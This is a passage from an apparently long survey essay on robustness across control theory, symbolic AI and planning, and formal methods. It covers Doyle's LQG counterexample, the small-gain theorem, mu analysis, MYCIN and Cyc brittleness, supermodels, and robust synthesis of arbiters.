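- 1 − (*m* − 1)*fd*

The second coefficient is positive only if *m* is below 1 + 1/(*fd*). With both gains equal to 20, an actuator that is 0.25% stronger than the model assumes is enough to destabilize the loop. If the actuator is 4.5% weaker, the first coefficient falls to zero and the loop is also unstable. Larger gains tighten both limits, so the margins can be arbitrarily small.

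Since *f* and *d* are both above 4, a 6.25% increase in gain makes the loop unstable for any choice of *q* and *σ*. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) warn that an LQG controller might work well when the plant's gain is 1 but be unstable at 0.9 or 1.1. With Doyle's plant, the loop is always unstable at 1.1.

The weakness comes from the filter's copy of the plant, in which *m* is still 1 after the real actuator has changed. Lehtomaki and colleagues prove that the LQ margins would return if the copy always changed along with the plant. That would require the designer to know about every change, but a margin is needed mainly for changes the designer doesn't know about.

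Doyle also pointed out that high gains result from putting a small penalty on control effort or assuming large disturbances. As a matter of folklore, control engineers often recommended both to make a loop less sensitive. He added that similar examples are easy to construct with plants that are stable on their own. He concluded that LQG designers, like their classical colleagues, have to check the margins of each design.

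### Recovering the margins, and whether they matter

As a remedy, the 1978 note suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise, but the noise has to enter in the right place. In Doyle's example, increasing the disturbance that affects both variables makes the loop less robust. Suppose the designer instead keeps *f* = 20 but designs the filter as if all the disturbance entered through the actuator, with 100 million times the intensity of the sensor noise. The loop then tolerates an actuator more than four times as strong as expected, or one that has lost 87% of its strength.

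The filter is no longer optimal for the real noise, and its high gain passes more sensor noise on to the actuator. This method, loop transfer recovery, can recover the full LQ margins only for minimum-phase plants. An aircraft that dips briefly before it climbs, for example, is not minimum-phase. Athans still considered the method a practical way to design controllers for several loops at once, and his group tried it on models of a jump jet and a jet engine.

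Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, later wrote that the LQ guarantees had turned out to have no practical value and that the idea of guaranteed margins was "a bit silly". He left the reasons for another paper, but his own example shows that a loop with a large phase margin can still be destabilized by a short delay. With *f* = 20 and exact knowledge of the state, the phase margin is 84 degrees, well above the guaranteed 60, yet a delay of 0.074 seconds is enough to destabilize the loop if time is measured in seconds. Raising *f* to 1,000 improves the phase margin to almost 90 degrees but cuts the permitted delay to less than two thousandths of a second. The permitted delay shrinks because the loop now reacts to much faster oscillations, and 90 degrees is a quarter of a cycle, which takes less time when the oscillation is faster.

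Lehtomaki and colleagues had pointed out in 1980 that the phase of a real plant is completely unknown at high enough frequencies, so no phase margin short of 180 degrees would be adequate there. The only safe option is to keep the gain below 1 at those frequencies. A guarantee that holds for every LQ regulator cannot account for this, because it doesn't include the frequencies at which a particular model becomes unreliable.

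### The small-gain theorem

The alternative was to specify how wrong the model might be and then test the loop against every plant within that range. Laub (1979), in *Robust Stability of Linear Systems*, gave a general definition of this kind. Suppose a property holds for a system's nominal parameters, and let *d* be the distance from those parameters to the nearest ones for which the property fails. The property is robust if *d* is "large". Laub put the word in quotation marks because the distance required depends on the application.

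Control theorists found this distance for a feedback loop using the small-gain theorem, which George Zames and Irwin Sandberg developed in the 1960s for nonlinear systems. A system's gain here is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. If two stable systems feed into each other and the product of their gains is less than 1, every signal shrinks as it goes around the loop, so the loop is stable. Engineers apply the theorem to an uncertain plant by treating the modeling error as one system and everything else as the other.

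If the heater in the earlier example is 1 + *δ* times as strong as assumed, the modeling error has a gain of |*δ*|. The rest of the loop responds most strongly to a constant disturbance, for which its gain is 1. The theorem therefore guarantees stability if *δ* is between −1 and 1, which covers any working heater less than twice as strong as assumed. The loop actually stays stable up to four times the assumed strength, so the upper limit is stricter than necessary. The lower limit is exact, because at *δ* = −1 the heater produces no heat and the error never shrinks.

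Besides changes in strength, the test covers any other stable modeling error with a gain below 1, including errors that combine weak heating with odd timing. To cover some errors with larger gains, engineers compare the error's gain with that of the rest of the loop at each frequency. For example, a reading that arrives one adjustment late produces an error with a gain of 2 for the fastest possible swings, but the rest of the loop reduces those swings to a third of their size, so the product is two thirds. This finer test proves that the loop with one late reading is stable for any heater less than twice as strong as assumed, which is the exact limit for that combination.

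The original theorem gave only a sufficient condition. Doyle explains that robust control theorists added the converse, that if the product of the gains reaches 1, some modeling error in the permitted set destabilizes the loop. For that set, the test is neither too strict nor too lenient. If it seems too strict, the engineer has included modeling errors that cannot occur.

### Noise that behaves like an opponent

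For a stable linear system with one input and one output, the gain in the small-gain theorem is the peak of the system's frequency response. With several inputs and outputs, it is the largest amplification over all frequencies and all combinations of inputs. In both cases the gain is called the H-infinity norm, after a space of functions that G. H. Hardy studied. Zames introduced the norm to control theory in 1981, and finding the controller that minimizes it became a major research problem of the 1980s.

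LQG minimizes a different quantity, the H2 norm, which measures how much the output varies when the disturbance is white noise (random and equally strong at all frequencies). Suppose that random draughts change the temperature of the heated room by a root-mean-square 1 °C between adjustments. The room's temperature then has a standard deviation of 1.15 °C. An opponent with draughts of the same average strength could hold the room 2 °C away from its target by always blowing in the same direction. The loop's H2 norm is 1.15, and its H-infinity norm is 2.

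Real draughts are not aimed at a system's weakest frequency. Doyle concedes that designing against noise that concentrates there would seem misguided, except that it let engineers use one measure for both noise and modeling errors. "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything," he wrote. Huber's game also had an imaginary opponent, who chose the contamination, but Huber wanted protection against bad data for its own sake. The control theorists mainly wanted protection against a wrong model and accepted the assumption of worst-case noise to get it. Researchers in reinforcement learning later borrowed the idea of such an opponent.

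Early solutions to H-infinity control problems required heavy computation and produced very complicated controllers. In the late 1980s, Doyle, Keith Glover and others found much simpler formulas that closely resembled those of LQG, and the old division between optimal and robust control began to disappear. By 1996, Fernando Paganini had found a way to treat noise more realistically. He defined a set of signals that pass statistical tests for white noise and took the worst case over that set, which excludes disturbances such as a constant draught.

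### Several uncertainties at once

Testing one loop at a time misses some dangers in systems with several controls, as an example by Lehtomaki and colleagues shows. Their plant has two variables, each of which decays on its own. The first control signal affects only the first variable. The second signal affects both variables, the first 50 times as strongly as the second. The controller feeds each variable back with its sign reversed.

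The loop remains stable however much either or both gains increase, but it becomes unstable if slightly more than 8% of the first command leaks into the second with its sign reversed. Changing the gains one at a time would not reveal this weakness, and neither would the determinant in the standard stability test, because the factor of 50 drops out of it.

*Robustness of multiloop linear feedback systems* (Doyle, 1979) proposed using singular values instead. The largest singular value of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch a vector, so it captures the strongest combined effect of several signals. In the two-variable example, this approach guarantees stability under any modeling error of up to about 7%, including leaks from one control to the other. It correctly identifies the danger, but the 7% limit is far too pessimistic if the engineer knows that the two controls are electrically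 separate, so that no leak can occur and only the two gains can be wrong.

In 1982 Doyle introduced the structured singular value, which he denoted by the Greek letter *μ*, to make use of such knowledge:

*μ* = 1 / (size of the smallest modeling error of the permitted form that destabilizes the loop).

If every kind of leak is possible, the peak value of *μ* in the example is about 14, the reciprocal of 7%. If only the two gains can be wrong, the peak is 0.5, so each gain can be off by less than 200%. A loss of 200% reverses the control's effect, which then increases errors as fast as they decay on their own. Safonov had defined the reciprocal of *μ* two years earlier under the name excess stability margin.

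Calculating *μ* is harder than defining it. One method uses the fact that units of measurement don't affect stability. Expressing the second variable and its control in different units can change the factor of 50 to 5 or 0.05, which also changes the ordinary singular value. If the two modeling errors are independent, the singular value is an upper limit on *μ* whatever the units, so the engineer can search for the units that make it lowest. Safonov and Fan report that Doyle proved the lowest limit equal to *μ* for up to three independent modeling errors, provided each can alter both gain and phase. Safonov and Doyle then showed that the search is a convex problem, so an algorithm cannot get stuck at a false minimum.

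In the same year, Doyle, Joseph Wall and Gunter Stein showed how to use *μ* to check both stability and performance in one calculation. A stable loop can still perform badly, for instance by letting the room drift five degrees from its target. They represented the performance requirement as an additional, fictitious modeling error. If the loop would remain stable with this error as well as the real ones, it meets the requirement for every plant in the set.

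The answer still depends on the set the engineer chooses. Lehtomaki and colleagues observed that a model is usually accurate only for a limited range of inputs, that its makers rarely state this range, and that systems theory has no "truth in modeling" law requiring them to. They thought engineers could learn how wrong a model might be only through experience with real applications.

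## Symbolic AI and planning: repairable solutions and knowledge that covers the unexpected

Control engineers complained that model builders rarely stated where their models stopped being accurate. AI researchers met a similar problem in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that represent a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. An expert system could rival specialists on the cases its designers had in mind but give dangerous advice about a case just outside them. Researchers called such programs brittle, and "robust" came to describe a program with enough knowledge to cope outside its narrow domain.

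People who wrote planning and scheduling programs also complained of brittleness, but they meant that the plans were brittle. They call a plan robust if it still works when something goes wrong, or if it is easy to repair.

### An expert system and a cholera patient

MYCIN, one of the best-known expert systems, advised physicians on antibiotics for meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked about symptoms, laboratory results and suspected bacteria, then looked for rules whose conditions matched the answers. When people used it as intended, it scored higher than medical students, interns and practicing physicians, and about as high as specialists in bacterial disease.

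McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, considered MYCIN brittle, meaning that such programs are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't recognize their own limitations. MYCIN answered "unrecognized response" to any bacterium it had no rules for, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, which researchers came to understand only after the program was finished. But if a user reported cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the treatment ended.

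A physician can at least tell from the response to an unknown bacterium that they need to look elsewhere, whereas the cholera recommendation looks like competent advice. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and treatments, but not illness or death, so they could not express that a patient might die before a drug worked. McCarthy expected a physician to notice the omission. Experts gave him different reasons for not putting MYCIN into general use, and he suspected that the decision depended partly on how far people trusted doctors to understand its limits.

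*Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper on the Cyc project, describes the same weakness in a program for skin diseases. The program's rules are useless outside their domain, and it lacks basic facts, such as that inanimate objects don't get diseases.

In this first meaning of robustness, the target is a sensible answer and the perturbation is a problem the designers did not foresee. Nobody can list the perturbation set in advance, because any problem on the list would have been foreseen. Huber could calculate a worst case over all symmetric contamination, and Doyle could calculate one over all modeling errors of a given size. A designer of expert systems cannot do this and can only try to make the program cover more.

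### Writing the missing knowledge down, or learning it

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, quoted McCarthy's complaint and proposed a very large store of general knowledge as the remedy. They argued that people fall back on increasingly general knowledge when their specialist knowledge fails, but do so reluctantly because general knowledge is less powerful. Some of this general knowledge is in encyclopedias. Much of the rest is what encyclopedias assume their readers already know, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once.

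People also draw analogies with unrelated subjects. A doctor with no other ideas might think of treatment as warfare and try to contain the infection. Cyc was supposed to draw such analogies by comparing frames, which are records of concepts with labeled slots. Once it had matched bacteria with enemy soldiers and drugs with weapons, it could look for gaps. If it had a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within but no medical counterpart, it could suggest one and fill in most of the terms itself. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat later gave the name Breadth Hypothesis to the idea that intelligent behavior in unexpected situations requires both general knowledge to fall back on and analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields.

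John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, wanted programs to find their own rules. Bull and Kovacs, in *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, quote a 1986 book in which Holland and his co-authors promised performance and learning without the "brittleness" of most expert systems. *Adaptive Computation*, a retrospective on Holland's work, explains their method, the learning classifier system. Many if-then rules compete to post their results on a shared list. A rule gains strength if its predictions lead to rewards, and it passes part of the gain to earlier rules that made the success possible. A genetic algorithm recombines successful rules into new ones.

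Over time, this should produce a hierarchy in which broad rules about moving objects cover anything that more specific rules about insects do not. In familiar situations, strong rules win the competition, so a new and untested rule does no harm. It can be tried when no strong rule applies. Like Lenat, Holland therefore relied on general knowledge as a fallback, but he expected it to come from experience. Other methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, have since become more popular, and *Adaptive Computation* describes classifier systems as their forerunner.

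Lenat's team spent decades writing Cyc's knowledge by hand. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the total at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Lenat had predicted that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn by reading and running its own experiments. Liu concludes that this never happened and that the project failed.

Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, are more cautious. They think researchers still haven't conclusively settled Lenat's 1995 question of how far users would get with something simpler that lacked everyday common sense. They acknowledge great progress on Cyc's original uses, such as translation and understanding speech, and attribute much of it to advances in neural networks, automated agents and graphs of factual knowledge. Large language models perform very well on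 tasks that require world knowledge, but that knowledge is mostly implicit, and it is hard to guarantee when a model will use it.

This progress is strong evidence against the idea that people must write common sense down before a machine can use it. It does less to answer McCarthy's other complaint, because a program with broad knowledge can still give no warning when it reaches the limits of that knowledge. Cyc was a poor test of whether explicit knowledge would help, since few outsiders could use it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's closed design may be one reason for its lukewarm reception.

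### Marcus's ordinary adult

In *The Next Decade in AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2020) made robustness a goal for the whole of AI. He defined robust artificial intelligence as intelligence that need not be superhuman but applies its knowledge to a wide range of problems "in a systematic and reliable way". It combines knowledge from different sources, reasons flexibly and transfers what it learns between contexts, as people would expect of an ordinary adult.

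Marcus distinguished this from narrow intelligence, such as a game-playing program that can't cope with a board of a different size. He also contrasted it with what he called pointillistic intelligence, which succeeds in many cases but fails unpredictably in others that look much the same. His example was a vision system that generally recognized school buses but missed one lying on its side on a snowy road.

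An experiment he published in 1998 shows how such a failure can arise. He trained a simple neural network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. The network then correctly copied new even numbers, such as 1110 and 0110. Given 0011, it typically returned 0010, and given 1111, it returned 1110. A person would see that the rule is to copy every digit, but the network learned what to do with each digit separately, and the last one had always been 0.

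Marcus saw the same weakness in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. When a prompt mentioned clothes left at the dry cleaner's and asked where they were, GPT-2 continued with "at my mom's house". When another prompt described six frogs on a log, two of which left before three more joined, it gave the total as seventeen. Marcus argued that AI systems would "forever resemble GPT-2" unless they reasoned with detailed, structured models of the world. Current language models answer such questions correctly, although nobody wrote models of these situations into them. His prediction about the design AI systems would need has therefore held up poorly, at least for simple questions like these.

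Marcus has not given up the larger goal. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) proposed combining language models with a system like Cyc, which derives conclusions from explicit statements. Users could then audit every step of an argument and trace the source of each piece of knowledge. In an obituary, *Doug Lenat 1950 2023*, Marcus wrote that what Lenat attempted "still must be done". An auditable argument is useful even if a language model usually gets the right answer, but it is only as good as the statements it starts from.

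Marcus's definition of robustness has the same gap as McCarthy's complaint. "A wide range of problems" does not specify a perturbation set, and the ordinary adult is an informal standard for how much error to tolerate. Two people can accept the definition and still disagree about whether a particular system satisfies it, and neither can calculate a margin.

### Supermodels

In their paper on supermodels, Ginsberg and colleagues replaced this open-ended ideal with a property that a computer can check. They call a solution brittle if a small difficulty during execution can have an arbitrarily large effect on whether the solution still works. Their remedy is to choose a solution that always has another one close by.

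The problem is a logical formula whose variables are each true or false. In logic, a model is an assignment of values that satisfies the formula. An (*a*, *b*)-supermodel is a model that can be repaired after any perturbation that changes *a* or fewer variables, where the repair satisfies the formula again by changing at most *b* of the others.

The formula "*p* or *q*" might mean that at least one of two pumps must run. It has three models: both variables are true, only *p* is true, or only *q* is true. All three are (1, 1)-supermodels. For example, if only *p* is true and it becomes false, making *q* true makes the formula true again. The model with both true is also a (1, 0)-supermodel, because no repair is needed if either variable becomes false.

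More slack doesn't always help. If both variables are true and both change, the formula becomes false and no other variable is left to repair it. If only *p* is true and both change, *q* becomes true and the formula still holds. The model with only *p* true is therefore a (2, 1)-supermodel, while the model with both true is not. This result makes sense only if a stopped pump is as likely to start by accident as a running pump is to fail. Someone concerned only with failures needs a narrower perturbation set.

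Ginsberg and colleagues also showed how to rewrite a formula so that an ordinary solver will find supermodels. To find a (1, 0)-supermodel of "*p* or *q*", it is enough to add one copy of the formula with *p* negated and another with *q* negated. The solver must then satisfy "*p* or *q*", "not *p*, or *q*" and "*p*, or not *q*", which is possible only if both variables are true. Finding a supermodel is typically in the same complexity class as finding a model.

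Supermodels can be much rarer than models, though. The paper tested random formulas in which each clause requires at least one of three items to be true, where an item is a variable or its negation. Such formulas usually have a model up to about 4.2 clauses per variable, but (1, 1)-supermodels vanish at about 1.5.

If the solution must stay valid after any single change without repair, the limit is lower still. Every clause must then contain at least two true items, so one false item forces the other two to be true. With *r* clauses per variable, an item appears in 1.5*r* clauses on average, so making it false forces about 3*r* others. If *r* is more than one third, each forced value forces more than one other on average, and in a large formula this chain reaction leads to contradictions. For 100 variables, the limit is about 33 clauses. Practical problems have more structure than random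 formulas, so these figures don't apply to them directly, but a tightly constrained problem may well have solutions but no robust ones.

The paper recommended looking for robustness in the solution instead of the problem solver. Anyone with a supermodel can verify before starting that every listed failure has a small repair, no matter who carries it out. Even a clever problem solver can't guarantee this if its first plan uses up all the alternatives.

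### Schedules with more than two values

A variable in a schedule usually has more than two possible values, because an activity can start at many different times. *Super Solutions in Constraint Programming* (Hebrard, Hnich and Walsh, 2004) extended supermodels to such problems. In an (*a*, *b*)-super solution, if any *a* or fewer variables lose their values, a repairer can restore a valid solution by giving them new values and changing at most *b* other variables. The repairer chooses the new values, since these variables can have several alternatives, unlike true-or-false variables, which have only one.

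*Robust Solutions for Constraint Satisfaction and Optimization*, a follow-up paper by the same researchers, notes that people usually call a solution robust if future changes are unlikely to affect it. Judging this requires some knowledge of how likely the changes are. Super solutions avoid the need for probabilities by limiting the damage from every change in a set. This worst-case claim covers only values that become unavailable. A new constraint can rule out a combination of values that are each still available, and the method only approximates this by removing one of those values.

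Users can also state which variables may fail, which ones a repair may change and which new values are acceptable. Without such restrictions, every version of the three-hour heating schedule described earlier is a (1, 1)-supermodel, because any unused hour can replace a lost one. But a repair at four in the morning can't use an hour that has already passed, so the schedule from three to six is no longer guaranteed to be repairable once repairs must come later than the failure.

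Some problems are easy to solve but hard to solve robustly. Suppose a difficult scheduling problem gets one additional solution, which is to cancel every activity. A solution is now easy to find. But if it turns out that one activity can't be cancelled, all the others have to go back on the schedule too, so this solution can't be repaired with only a few changes. To find one that can, a program still has to search the original problem.

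Hebrard and colleagues tested their method on job-shop problems, in which each job is a series of activities on different machines. If a machine breaks down, its activity has to start later. They compared robust schedules with the shortest possible ones, averaging over 25 random problems per setting. When any machine could fail and repairs took four units of time, schedules that could absorb a breakdown without moving any other activity were 55% longer than the shortest. If other activities could also be moved, the increase fell to 33%. With only one unreliable machine and repairs that took two units, the increases were 10% and 6%.

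The method could add some robustness without lengthening the schedule. A problem often has several shortest schedules, and an ordinary solver stops at the first one it finds. By searching among them, the method increased the number of activities with an easy repair by 50–250%. In the larger problems where the researchers measured the extra computing time, the first 50% or so of improvement added a negligible amount.

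A standard shortcut can also make robust solutions look fragile. Solvers save time by keeping only one of several interchangeable solutions. In "*p* or *q*", a solver might discard the model in which only *q* is true because it mirrors the one in which only *p* is true. But if both are true and *p* fails, the discarded model is what remains, so the most robust solution would seem unable to survive that failure. The follow-up paper therefore turns the shortcut off while checking repairs. Elsewhere in the search, the shortcut saved even more effort for super solutions than for ordinary ones.

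### One heating schedule, three kinds of plan

Planning researchers have also defined robustness for cases in which nothing breaks but the planner lacks information. Suppose each hour of heating warms a room by 2 °C, the room loses no heat, and its temperature at six must be between 19 and 21 °C. If the room starts at 14 °C, three hours of heating bring it to 20 °C.

A conformant plan reaches its goal from every possible starting state, without any measurements along the way. If the goal is a temperature between 19 and 21 °C, and the temperature at midnight is between 13 and 15 °C, three hours of heating is a conformant plan because it raises the temperature by 6 °C. If the starting temperature could be anywhere from 12 to 16 °C, no heating time is guaranteed to work. Heating raises every possible temperature by the same amount, so the range remains 4 °C wide, and the goal allows only 2 °C.

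A heater that switches itself off at 20 °C could solve this problem. A plan to leave it on all night then succeeds from any starting temperature between 8 and 20 °C. The planner never learns how cold the room was, but the cut-off removes the uncertainty. Conformant planning is a worst-case approach whose perturbation set contains only starting states, so the plan isn't guaranteed to work if the power fails.

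Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues studied planning with incomplete knowledge of what actions do. The planner marks conditions that an action might require and effects that it might have. With *K* such possibilities, there are 2*ᴷ* complete descriptions of how the world might work, and a plan's robustness is the share of these in which it succeeds. More likely descriptions can count for more.

Suppose that heating between two and three might have no effect, because the building may cut the power then, and that heating between four and five might have no effect, because the ventilation may be running. These two doubts produce four possible descriptions:

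| Hours of heating | Descriptions in which the plan succeeds | Can it make up one lost hour later? |
|---|---|---|
| Two to five | 1 of 4 | Yes |
| Three to six | 2 of 4 | No |
| Midnight to two, then three to four | 4 of 4 | Yes |

The schedule from two to five scores worst because it uses both doubtful hours, although it can make up any single lost hour. The score is calculated as if nobody intervenes, and it depends heavily on the weights. If each problem has an independent 10% chance of being real, the schedule from two to five has an 81% chance of succeeding, and the schedule from three to six has a 90% chance. The score measures the average case, whereas robust Markov decision processes are used to plan for the worst probabilities within a stated range.

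Another approach is to replan during execution. The controller measures the temperature every hour and compares it with the predicted temperature. If the room is 2 °C too cold, the controller can make a new plan from the current state or repair the old one with as few changes as possible. Repair is preferable when people have already arranged their work around the old plan.

Monitoring and slack are useful only together. To recover from a lost hour, someone has to notice the loss while the schedule still has a spare hour left.

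### Noticing the failure

In *The Role of Agent-Modeling in Agent Robustness*, Kaminka, Tambe and Hopper (1998) address the difficulty of noticing failures. They worked on simulated helicopter pilots for large military exercises and wanted what they called post-failure robustness, the ability to detect, diagnose and recover from failures as they happen. This kind of robustness is a property of the agent carrying out a plan, so it belongs to the tradition that Ginsberg and colleagues criticized in the same year.

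In one exercise, three helicopters were to fly to a landmark, where two would land while the third scouted ahead. A faulty sensor kept one of the two from detecting the landmark, and it flew on toward the enemy with the scout, still following the instruction to keep formation. Its program had registered that its partner had landed but inferred nothing from this. Neither of the other helicopters reported a problem.

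The researchers collected dozens of such failures over three years. The designers could usually fix each one easily afterward, but could not have listed them all beforehand. A supermodel can protect only against failures that someone has represented as a change in one of its variables. The argument for robust solutions is therefore strongest where people know what tends to break, as with factory machines, and much weaker in an environment as varied as a simulated battlefield.

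Earlier monitoring methods compared an agent's behavior with an ideal version of its task. Kaminka and colleagues added a comparison with its teammates. The agent checks which of the plans it could carry out itself would produce the behavior it observes in a teammate. For example, a helicopter flying slowly six to eight meters above the ground matches the plan for flying close to the terrain. If a teammate seems to be waiting at a landmark while the agent's own plan is still to travel, something has probably gone wrong, and the agents can begin to diagnose the problem.

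The military experts who advised the project had expected the simulated pilots to handle such cases with common sense, even when following a strict procedure. The lost helicopter could have recovered if its program had contained the general knowledge that a team flying in formation lands together when it reaches the landing place. Spare alternatives in a plan did not help an agent that lacked this kind of knowledge, which McCarthy and Lenat had found missing from expert systems.

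## Formal methods: behaviour when the assumptions behind a specification fail

Researchers in formal methods try to exclude failures in advance by proving that a program meets its specification. The specification often has two parts, an assumption *A* about the environment and a guarantee *G* about the program's behaviour. The proof establishes "if *A*, then *G*". In logic, this statement is true whenever *A* is false, so any behaviour satisfies the specification once the environment violates the assumption.

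The proof about the heated room relied on an assumption about the network's output, and the strip of foil broke that assumption. *Synthesizing Robust Systems* (Bloem, Greimel and colleagues, 2009) describes a system that must accept up to 1,000 requests per second and answer each within a tenth of a second. If request 1,001 arrives within the same second, the system could delay an answer, drop the extra request or shut down. All three responses satisfy the specification, but some are clearly better than others.

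A longer specification solves only part of the problem. In *Specification-Centered Robustness*, Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues consider it unrealistic to specify the proper reaction to every fault, because doing so would be slow and error-prone and would clutter the specification. They want a definition of robustness that also applies to behaviour the specification leaves open.

### "Doesn't crash, doesn't hang"

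Software engineers already had an informal definition of robustness. The IEEE glossary of software terms (1990) defined it as how well a system, or a part of one, works correctly when it receives invalid inputs or runs under "stressful environmental conditions". The definition does not specify what counts as correct when the input is invalid.

In *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998) avoided the question of how software should behave when its specification's assumptions fail. They used a specification they called almost trivial: "doesn't crash, doesn't hang". They worried about companies reusing software in conditions it was not designed for. For example, the program that failed on Ariane 5 was reused from Ariane 4, which flew a different trajectory.

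Their project, Ballista, tested up to 233 functions that programs use to request services from an operating system. It used combinations of 190 test values, some valid and some exceptional, covering 20 types of data. The function that reads a file, for example, takes a file, a memory buffer and a length, which had 13, 15 and 16 test values, so testing every combination took 3,120 tests. Combinations mattered because one exceptional value can hide the effect of another. On several systems, a request to write zero bytes succeeded whatever the other inputs were, but a request to write some bytes from an invalid address crashed the program.

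On each of the ten operating systems tested, between 42% and 63% of the functions failed at least once. The average failure rate per function ranged from 10% on AIX to 23% on QNX. On three systems, a single function could crash the entire machine. These rates don't count bugs or predict how often a system fails in ordinary use, because they give every test value equal weight.

Ballista could not detect a wrong result returned without an error message, so a function could pass its tests and still be incorrect. A function could also fail the tests without violating its specification. On one system, two functions that jump to a given place in a program failed every test, although the relevant standard did not require them to recover from an invalid destination.

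Such failures still occur. It Will Never Work in Theory's *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (2021) reports an experiment in which random input made 9 of 74 standard command-line programs crash or hang on Linux, 15 of 78 on FreeBSD and 12 of 76 on macOS. These rates were somewhat higher than those found by the same kind of test in 1995 and 2000.

### Counting the errors on both sides

Ballista gives each test a pass or a fail, whereas Roderick Bloem and his co-authors wanted to compare how badly a system fails with how badly its environment has failed. They work on synthesis, in which a computer program builds a system from its specification. A human designer would rarely make a system shut down because of one extra request, but a synthesis program has no built-in criterion for what is natural. Bloem and his co-authors have seen such programs produce several systems with what they call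 a "sulk state", which the system enters after the environment's first mistake and never leaves.

Bloem, Greimel and colleagues use an arbiter, a circuit that shares one resource between two clients, as their main example. It must grant each request in the next step and never grant both clients access at once. To make this possible, the specification assumes that the clients never make requests at the same time. The researchers compare three arbiters that all satisfy the specification, counting one environment error for each pair of simultaneous requests. System errors can be counted as unanswered requests.

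- One arbiter, which an existing synthesis program produced, can ignore client 2 forever after a single double request. One environment error therefore leads to an unlimited number of system errors.
- Another arbiter recovers, but grants neither request while double requests continue. A hundred of them in a row leave 200 requests unanswered.
- The best arbiter always grants one of the two requests, so a hundred double requests leave only 100 unanswered.

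A system is robust by their definition if a finite number of environment errors never causes an infinite number of system errors. It is *k*-robust if there is a constant *d* such that, at every point in every run,

system errors ≤ *k* × environment errors + *d*.

The arbiter that ignores client 2 isn't robust, the one that grants neither request is 2-robust, and the best one is 1-robust. The errors of a finite-state system either stay within some such proportion or can grow without limit, so every robust finite-state system is *k*-robust for some *k*.

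The synthesis program finds the most robust system by solving a game. One player chooses inputs to make the ratio of system errors to environment errors as large as possible, and the other chooses outputs to keep it small. As in Huber's game against nature, the solution is the strategy that does best in the worst case.

The value of *k* depends on how the user counts errors. Suppose a client makes a request in two successive steps and the arbiter grants neither. This is two errors if the user counts unanswered requests, but only one if the count restarts after each violation. Robustness doesn't imply correctness. A system that makes one mistake at the start, without any environment error, violates its specification but can still be robust because the constant *d* allows for that mistake.

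In *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012) added the basic version of robustness, without a target for *k*, to a synthesis program. In simulations, the resulting arbiters usually recovered from an environment error with one error of their own or none. But for ten clients, the description of the circuit grew from 1,072 lines to 90,215, and the time to produce it rose from under a second to almost an hour. For 15 clients, the description had about six million lines and took more than seven hours to produce.

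Counting violations works only if the violations can be observed. Nobody can observe a violation of "every hungry person eventually eats", because the meal might still come. For requirements like this, Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues instead count how many of them fail. In their example, five philosophers sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbors. Each needs two chopsticks to eat and keeps them until full, and the specification assumes that everyone who eats is eventually full. If one philosopher never stops eating, a schedule that serves one person at a time starves the other four. A schedule that serves fixed pairs, and waits for both people to finish, starves three. A schedule that gives free chopsticks to the next person who can use them starves only the two neighbors of the philosopher who never stops.

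Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, describe a further problem: a synthesized system can satisfy "if *A*, then *G*" by making *A* false. Similarly, a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured could keep the promise by injuring one. Suppose an arbiter must grant every request, on the assumption that its client will keep making requests but will never repeat one before receiving a grant. If the arbiter never grants anything, the client cannot satisfy both parts of the assumption, so the arbiter meets its specification.

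A limit on the ratio of a system's errors to its environment's errors does not stop the system from forcing errors on the environment, because each forced error allows the system more errors of its own. The 2009 paper therefore offers a stricter condition, under which the system must not make the first error.

The 2014 paper also criticizes robust synthesis for considering only the worst case. An air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals may still handle 101 planes if they arrive in a convenient pattern. If some other pattern makes failure unavoidable, a worst-case measure does not count the system's ability to handle the convenient one.

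### Continuous programs

Robust synthesis requires somebody to define what an error is. In *Continuity Analysis of Programs*, Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2010) proposed testing whether a small change in a program's input could cause a large change in its output, which needs no list of errors. They had in mind controllers with slightly unreliable sensors.

Many computer scientists thought that software would almost always fail such a test. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas argued that reliable software is hard to write because the functions describing it are not continuous. The discontinuity usually comes from a branch, an instruction of the form "if *B*, do this, otherwise do that", because the slightest change in the input can switch the program from one action to the other.

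Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012), in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, argued that many everyday programs are continuous despite their branches. Under their definition, adapted from the standard mathematical one, a program is continuous at an input if, for every tolerance *ε* on the output, there is some *δ* such that changing the input by less than *δ* changes the output by less than *ε*.

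A sorting program, for example, turns 3.0, 1.0 and 2.9 into 1.0, 2.9 and 3.0. If noise changes the input to 2.8, 1.1 and 3.0, the program takes different branches, and the first and third items trade places in the output. The sorted list is now 1.1, 2.8 and 3.0, so the value at each position has changed by at most 0.1, although one input changed by 0.2.

Their method checks a branch by proving that both alternatives are continuous and that they give the same result wherever a tiny change could switch between them. A heating controller might contain the rule "if the required power exceeds the maximum, use the maximum, otherwise use the required power". The two alternatives agree when the required power equals the maximum, so the rule is continuous. The rule "if the room is below 20 °C, use full power, otherwise use none" is discontinuous at 20 °C. The method never wrongly certifies a program,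 but it can fail to recognize one that is continuous.

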